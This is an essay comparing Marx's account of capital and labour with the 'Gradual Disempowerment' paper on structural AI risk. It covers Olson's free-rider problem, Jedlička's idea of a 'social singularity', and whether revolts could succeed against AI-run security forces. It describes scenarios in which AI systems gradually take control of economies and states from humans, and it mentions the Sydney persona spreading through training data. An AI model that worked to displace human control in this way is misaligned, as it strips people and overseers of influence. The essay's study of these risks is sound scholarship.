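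Marx writes that people whom capital cannot use become "a mere encumbrance". "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts a very similar fate for nearly everyone. The two accounts largely agree about what happens to people whom the economy no longer needs, but disagree about how well those people were doing while it still needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US GDP has been stable at 60% for over a century, which counts against part of Marx's view. In Marx's workshop, workers add six shillings of value, and their wages fall from five shillings to three, or from 83% to 50% of that value, but still buy the same goods. If this had been the general pattern in America, labour's share would have kept falling as productivity rose. Since it stayed roughly constant, pay must have risen about as fast as output. American workers evidently gained a great deal from being needed, with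 the help of unions and laws. A steady share needn't be fair, however, and Marx would still call much of the other 40% surplus-value.

In 1962 the economist Joan Robinson, who took Marx seriously without accepting his theory of value, wrote that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. She was thinking of people without regular work in South-East Asia and the Caribbean, but her remark also describes the change from Marx's factory to a fully automated one.

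Marx and writers on structural AI risk still differ over what to hope for. If people are safe because the economy needs their work, automation makes them less safe even if it makes them richer. Marx, however, thought machines could give people free time, which he considered the basis of all free development. He complained in the *Grundrisse* that the capitalist "usurps" the free time that workers create for society. He would therefore have welcomed an economy that needs little labour, provided everybody owned it together.

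Common ownership would not satisfy Kulveit and his co-authors, because it would leave people dependent on the state, just as payments out of AI profits would. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but in an automated economy they would have nothing else to sell if they lost their share. This seems to be a strong reply to Marx, who never had to answer it because the workers in his theory remain indispensable until they take control.

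The two accounts are compatible on this point if one separates the description from the judgement. A researcher can believe both that employers exploit the workers they need and that those workers would be worse off if nobody needed them.

### Rats, cancer cells and capitalists

Alexander's examples include rats on an island, tumours and armies as well as sweatshops. Marx would probably have objected to grouping these together for the same reason he objected to Malthus. In the *Grundrisse*, he argues that Malthus reduces relations that differ between societies to two series of numbers, in which people multiply geometrically and food only arithmetically. Marx answers that every way of producing has its own law of population.

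Marx says hunting peoples were overpopulated at numbers that look tiny today, because each hunter needed a great deal of land. Ancient cities sent surplus citizens, who were far from paupers, abroad to found colonies. He says one never hears of surplus slaves in antiquity. The inmates of an English workhouse, by contrast, were surplus because no employer could profit from them, however much grain there was. Marx credits Ricardo with seeing that workers in this position lack employment rather than food.

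The same objection applies to the copied minds that Hanson and Bostrom describe, whose numbers grow until each one earns only what it costs to run. Whether this happens depends partly on who owns them. A company that controlled all the copies would stop making more before that point, since each new one would lower the price of the others' work. Copies that owned themselves and wanted descendants might continue. Calling the outcome "Malthusian" leaves out the question of ownership, which a follower of Marx would ask first.

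Marx thought that free competition also belongs to a particular period. Craftsmen in the heyday of the guilds found all the freedom they needed within guild rules, which became barriers only once production had outgrown them. He writes that regarding free competition as the final form of human freedom amounts to calling middle-class rule the culmination of world history, "an agreeable thought for the parvenus of the day before yesterday".

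Nintil, which defends markets against Alexander, makes a related criticism. Evolution works only on what already exists, whereas people who see a shortage or a meteorite coming can prepare for it. Firms also learn from one another, while animals mostly pass on what they have to their own offspring. Marx, capitalism's best-known critic, also has reason to reject the comparison between a company and a rat, because some of the mill-owners and potters he describes petitioned for limits on working hours, while rats can't petition for a law that limits the size of their families.

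Alexander has a good answer because his broader theory covers important cases that Marx's misses. States fought and armed themselves long before capitalism, and the Soviet Union kept up a nuclear arms race with the United States even though it had no private owners of capital. Marx's analysis of capital also doesn't explain why a government that planned its whole economy and staffed it with AI would neglect its citizens.

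A theory of structural AI risk therefore has to cover more than capital, but it doesn't obviously have to cover cancer. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make falls between these in scope. It covers economies, cultures and states, and would apply under any system of ownership. Marx's objection to Malthus applies to their paper only in a mild form.

A theory's scope also affects what its supporters think people can do about destructive competition. If much of it comes from the way people currently organise production, they may be able to reduce it by changing that. But if it is a feature of all life, they can expect to escape it only through something permanent and extremely powerful, such as Alexander's Gardener. Partly because his theory is so broad, Alexander expects ordinary institutions to fail eventually, though he never says they are useless.

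### Who loses, and who could act together

Marx's capitalist has to serve capital, as his workers do, but he lives in comfort while they lose their health and time. In "Gradual Disempowerment", humanity as a whole loses. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They add that people may also hand much of that power to the AI systems themselves, in which case the small group eventually loses too.

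Marx and the structural account of AI risk could both be right, but about different stages. People who live on wages would lose their income first, and owners might do very well for decades. A class analysis would describe this period better than a theory about humanity as a whole, because some people would have strong reasons to speed up the process. Class analysis would become less useful if the owners later lost control of what they owned.

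The two disagree more about remedies. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls for technical research and better governance, and admits that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Marx supported laws such as the limit on the working day, but he thought the rule of capital would end only when private ownership of the means of production did. Both revolution and regulation, though, require very many people to act together.

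The American economist Mancur Olson explained why this is hard in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and he applied the argument to Marx directly. Suppose that 10,000 workers could raise their pay through a campaign. Each contribution costs the worker 5 and adds 50 to the total pay of the whole group. If all of them contribute, each pays 5 and gains 50. But a single worker's contribution brings him only

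50 / 10,000 = 0.005,

so he is 4.995 better off if he keeps his money, whatever the others do. The structure is that of Alexander's fish farms. Olson concluded that large groups of rational, self-interested people won't act for their common interest without compulsion or some benefit reserved for those who take part. Unions have used both, for example by making membership a condition of employment or by offering insurance to members. A shared class interest isn't enough, so Olson thought that Marx's theory of class action contradicted his own picture of people as calculating and selfish.

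Olson's argument also implies that employers have an advantage, because a small group organises more easily than a large one. Twenty mill-owners can meet in one room, and each can see whether the others have paid. This may help explain why the campaign against factory legislation was so effective.

The problem is even worse for "Gradual Disempowerment", because humanity is larger than any class. Factory workers can see who crosses a picket line and refuse to speak to him, but billions of strangers can't do this to everyone who replaces an employee with AI. Many of those who would benefit from restraint are also not yet alive. Structural AI risk researchers therefore have to answer Alexander's complaint that Marx took coordination for granted. "Gradual Disempowerment" says openly that it has no answer.

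Jon Elster, an analytical Marxist, tried to repair Marx's theory with the same tools Olson used against it. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), he defined class consciousness as a class's ability to overcome the free-rider problem. To see how this might work, suppose a worker in the example above would feel ashamed if he held back while nearly everyone else contributed, and would give up 6 to avoid the feeling. He now does better by contributing, since holding back saves him only 4.995. If hardly anyone else contributes, he feels no shame and keeps his money. The campaign can therefore settle with either nearly everybody joining or nearly nobody. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which workers mainly need confidence in one another. Daily contact in a factory can provide that confidence, as Marx expected.

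Elster's version also narrows the gap between Marx and Alexander. He admired Marx's observation that each capitalist wants his own workers to spend little but other capitalists' workers to be good customers. They can't all have this at once. A firm that replaces its staff with AI while counting on other firms to keep paying wages is in the same position. This is a multipolar trap, and a reader who met Marx through Elster would find many more.

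But Elster reached that position by removing much of what makes Marx distinctive. He rejected the labour theory of value, insisted that explanations start from individuals and their choices, and criticised Marx for treating capital as something with aims of its own. He therefore sides with Alexander on the order of explanation, because in his account the pressure comes from the other players and not from a nature that capital has before those players meet. The remaining ideas are easier for an AI researcher to accept, but also easier to find in other writers.

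Marx's remedy relies partly on strikes, but once AI can do their jobs, even workers who have overcome the free-rider problem have little to gain by striking. Anyone who hopes that workers will take control of the machines should want this to happen before the machines can replace them. Marx saw no such deadline, because he expected capitalism to make the working class larger and better organised over time.

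### Disagreement as a reason for silence

Authors often cite people they think are wrong, and Marx did so constantly. The *Grundrisse* calls Malthus a "baboon" and then discusses his theory of population for pages. It also describes a book by the Scottish clergyman Thomas Chalmers as in many respects "ridiculous and repulsive". Marx despised Chalmers, yet he quotes him at length and credits him with seeing that a merchant who has £20,000 this year mainly wants to have £24,000 next year, whatever the money will buy, which is close to Marx's own account of what capital is for.

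"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that an economy can thrive without workers, and Marx is the most famous author of a theory on which it can't. That disagreement about labour would have given anyone writing the paper with his theory in mind a good reason to mention him. A paragraph on why he was wrong would have strengthened the paper's case and might also have reassured readers who suspected it of being socialist.

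Disagreement could still have discouraged researchers from citing Marx indirectly. Economists rejected the labour theory of value long ago, so a modern paper on automation has no more need to refute it than a paper on combustion has to refute phlogiston. A researcher who knows Marx only for that theory would leave him out because of a real theoretical difference that has little bearing on the parts of his work closest to hers. The other four disagreements are less likely to have kept anyone from citing him, because a researcher would have to read a fair amount of Marx to discover them.

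## Writers who join Marx and AI risk

A few writers connect Marx with the dangers of AI, and several others compare AI with capitalism without using him. Their work gives some idea of what research on structural AI risk would gain by citing him. The gain would be clearest if his ideas changed a prediction, a measurement or a remedy.

### Capital as a system that learns

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) treat capital as a system that behaves somewhat like an AI. They compare Marx's claim that money circulating as capital has no limit with definitions by Nick Land and by Friedrich Hayek, a leading defender of free markets, and build a model from what the three have in common.

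The model uses ideas from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that bring a reward. Carissimo and Korecki divide capital into small units, much like cents. Each unit allows whoever controls it to observe something and do something, and some actions produce more units. The controller may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system, and its goal is to make

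*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. Here *r* is the capital gained in each round, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later gains count. Take an invented choice between 10 at once and 5 in each of three rounds, starting now. If γ is 0.9, the three payments count as 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55, so the controller prefers them. If γ is 0.5, they count as only 8.75, and it takes the 10.

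The model contains no workers. Any action can produce new capital, so an AI system can replace a person without a change to the equations. Carissimo and Korecki therefore think it is possible for a fully automated system of capital to stop depending on humanity. They can reach this conclusion only because they leave out Marx's theory of profit. The model also assumes that controllers want ever more capital, so it doesn't explain why a firm without rivals would keep expanding, a question Marx also left open.

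Their more useful proposal is to measure entropy, which in information theory is the uncertainty of an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that two sums of money can each go into housing or computing, with equal probability. If two owners decide independently, there are four equally likely combinations, and the entropy is 2 bits. If one owner always sends both sums to the same place, there are only two combinations, and the entropy is 1 bit. Falling entropy might indicate that fewer independent decisions were determining where an economy's money went.

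Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurements of this general kind, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. But entropy would also fall if thousands of independent investors reacted to the same news, and calculating it for a real economy would take far more data than anyone has. Carissimo and Korecki leave the testing to later work. The formula comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon and does not draw on Marx.

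### The comparison without Marx

Dominic Leggett is the only critic of capitalism whom Kulveit and colleagues quote on the subject, so Marx might have entered their sources through him. In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Leggett argues that a superintelligence may already exist in the form of the corporate market. He reasons that a computer needn't be made of silicon, and that a market computes who gets what from supply and demand. He gives three reasons why this market pursues returns above everything else: limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, so most of them care only about returns; the law makes managers put shareholders first; and the most ruthless companies attract more capital and expand.

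The last reason is close to Marx's account of accumulation, but Leggett's poster on the argument refers to Thomas Hobbes, Adam Smith and Nick Bostrom and never mentions Marx. This omission weakens the argument little. Its first two reasons concern company law, which a legislature could change without abolishing private ownership. The second is probably too strong, because American courts rarely overrule managers' business decisions, but citing Marx wouldn't fix that.

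The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also compared AI to older institutions. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, shoggoths are shapeless artificial servants that rebel against their makers, and rationalists used them as an image of what lies behind a friendly chatbot. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, including markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. They argued that the real Singularity, when inhuman forces transformed society, began with the industrial revolution. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) traces the idea to a piece Shalizi wrote in 2012, five years before Chiang's essay.

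Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi rely mainly on Hayek when they write about markets. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which they wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, uses his argument that prices summarise more information than anyone could grasp. Hayek mostly welcomed the lack of control over markets and Marx condemned it, but a writer can draw on either of them to describe a system that nobody controls.

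This comparison does lead to a different prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, also by Farrell and Shalizi, expects AI to bring another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" and calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That objection applies to stories about machines that seize power, but it is weaker against "Gradual Disempowerment", because a firm can hand its decisions to software that has no motives. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* discusses Farrell and Shalizi's argument under a title adapted from the Marxist philosopher György Lukács, who wrote about how relations between people come to look like things.

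*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely 2024), the cover story of *Jacobin*'s winter issue, describes the conflict over AI as capitalism against humanity but draws little on Marx, even though *Jacobin* is a socialist magazine. It mentions him in a joke about optimists whose AI utopia makes him "seem unimaginative". Lovely also complains that the left has been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone, so the left has evidently neglected AI risk much as AI safety research has neglected Marx.

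One reader objected that other economic systems would build dangerous AI too. The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did in 1980, and it had accidents at Chernobyl and at Sverdlovsk, where a military laboratory leaked anthrax. Lovely answered that governments have to consider stability and popular support as well as growth, while firms can leave other people to bear the risk. He would therefore expect private companies to pursue human-level AI more aggressively than states. This prediction fits the fact that the leading developers are companies, but it relies on externalities, a standard concept in economics.

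### Capital that no longer needs people

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, use Marx much more fully. They start from his term "general conditions of production", meaning facilities that nearly every business comes to rely on, such as canals, railways and later electricity. They expect AI to become another of these conditions, as a "means of cognition". Dyer-Witheford predicted in an interview with DigiLabour, *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism* (2019), that a few large companies would sell AI through the cloud to businesses that couldn't do without it. He named Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM in the United States, and Baidu and Alibaba in China. He didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic, but both came to depend on cloud companies he did name.

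Marx's concept thus leads to a prediction about who will have power during the transition, a question "Gradual Disempowerment" covers in less detail. The book's longer-term forecast is very close to that paper's. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that people who hope AI will free them from capital should consider the reverse, in which "capital becomes free from the human". Khreiche (2020), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, quotes its suggestion that human-level AI might leave humanity as "outdated hardware".

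The remedies differ more. According to the publisher's description of *Inhuman Power*, only communist revolution can avert this fate. Dyer-Witheford rejects a universal basic income, because people living on it would still be at the mercy of whoever owned the machines. He would prefer much greater equality and less economic growth, which would reduce the demand for AI. He presents this as a personal opinion, and some of his co-authors would rather explore communist uses of AI. Most of the world would have to take part in his plan, since a country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

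A LessWrong post, *What do you think should be done?*, connects Marx to disempowerment in a few lines. It quotes the *Communist Manifesto*'s claim that capital depends on wage labour, and observes that AI makes this labour less valuable. If capital stops depending on workers, they lose their political power. The post accepts Marx's explanation of workers' strength and draws a conclusion he never considered. Another LessWrong post discusses Marx's hopes for automation. One reader replied that it wouldn't be enough for AI developers to take risks seriously, since the harder problem is finding people clever enough to make AI safe. A change in economic incentives, Marxist or otherwise, would not solve that problem.

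### A diagnosis that changes the outcome

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more interested in how people responded to Marx's theory than in the theory itself. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he recalls that movements on behalf of workers and women took up Marx's analysis, and that opponents from social democrats to fascists developed their own ideologies against it. He argues that organised groups change their society when they adopt a diagnosis of it, though he doesn't claim that a theory causes conflict by itself.

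A prediction can come true because people believe it. In Merton's example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, and it fails because they withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks a prediction about AI could also defeat itself. If enough people expect machines to take away their influence, they may prevent that from happening. He calls this kind of turning point a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society enough to redirect AI development, possibly before such AI exists.

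Jedlička complains that the feedback in "Gradual Disempowerment" only makes things worse. In its account, companies use their profits to influence politics and then earn more, but nobody notices the trend and slows it down. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form groups and fight over it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He says such revolts often had only brief direct effects, though he cites the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who thought the threshing machines never returned on the old scale. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that AI systems learn from.

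Jedlička imagines two hostile camps. "AI-loyalists" would include both the owners and the employees of AI companies, because both make their living from the industry. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost jobs or autonomy. This resembles Marx's class conflict, but people's dependence on AI divides them more than ownership does. Personal attachment could also create loyalists. In a 2026 experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may resent machines that tell them what to do.

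He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party can restrict both AI and what people say about it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may end up as those where people have the least influence.

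Jedlička's argument changes the prediction mostly by adding possible outcomes. A backlash might stop AI development, or governments might suppress the backlash and emerge stronger. He also allows for decades of gradual disempowerment followed by a sudden revolution. He offers no probabilities, and it is hard to see what events would count against him. Still, he gives good reason to doubt any forecast in which billions of people lose their influence and hardly react. His argument also matters in practice for researchers, because a published warning can affect the events it predicts.

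### Whether a revolt could succeed

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. Governments depend on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. This limits how much a ruler can harm the population those forces come from. AI-run security forces would remove this limit, and better surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it spreads.

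Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter on the difficulty of predicting upheavals. Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on. The first person starts, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the police remove the second person beforehand, the third sees only one rioter and stays out, and so does everyone after. Because a small change in a crowd makes a large difference, outsiders can rarely foresee a riot. A state that knew how many others each person needed could prevent this one with a single arrest. Jedlička concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI with enough data might anticipate such upheavals, or even set them off.

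Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in "rentier states", which depend less on taxpayers because they live on income such as oil revenue. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the concept in 1970 from the case of Iran. In 1979 a revolution overthrew the Shah, after oil workers had gone on strike and the army had declared itself neutral. Oil money let his government rely less on taxpayers, but it was still vulnerable because it needed oil workers and soldiers, whose work AI could also take over.

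The reply in "Gradual Disempowerment" is therefore strong once machines run the security forces and essential industries, but much weaker before then, while strikes and mutinies can still work. Jedlička's emphasis on expectations matters most in that earlier period, since people may act on a danger they foresee. The disagreement is largely about timing, and neither paper shows whether people will organise before governments automate their police and armies.

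### Old theory in new papers

Critics can fairly say that research on structural AI risk repackages some older social theory. Marx described how competition forces owners to adopt machines, how machines weaken strikes and how rich employers bend the law. *Inhuman Power* is a closer predecessor, because it applied such ideas to AI more than five years before "Gradual Disempowerment", which doesn't cite it.

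Kulveit and colleagues also go further than Marx in expecting AI that could replace capitalists as well as workers. In Marx's account, machines still need owners to decide what to do with the profits.

In their account of culture, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could spread an ideology even if it ruined its human followers. Ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Their example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, which then became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could make Llama 3.1, a model from another company, behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the character survived partly because machines reproduce it easily, which Marx did not anticipate in his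 remarks on the family.

The account of states is less original, since it combines Tilly's argument about soldiers and taxes with existing work on rentier states, citing both. It adds the question of what happens when a government hardly needs its population for anything, including drafting and interpreting its laws.

There is a good case for leaving Marx out of such work. Carissimo and Korecki's measurement doesn't depend on him, and Leggett manages without him, as do Farrell and Shalizi. Jedlička could have illustrated the power of a diagnosis with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), whose warning about pesticides helped lead to restrictions on DDT. Researchers who relied on Marx would also have to explain which of his disputed claims they accepted, starting with the labour theory of value, and would gain few predictions.

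The case against citing Marx is weaker for remedies. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, and they expect companies to look for ways around such rules. *Capital* describes in detail how mill-owners evaded the Ten Hours Act and acquitted one another in court. Researchers studying how a law on human oversight might fail could learn from and cite that history without accepting Marx's views on value or revolution.
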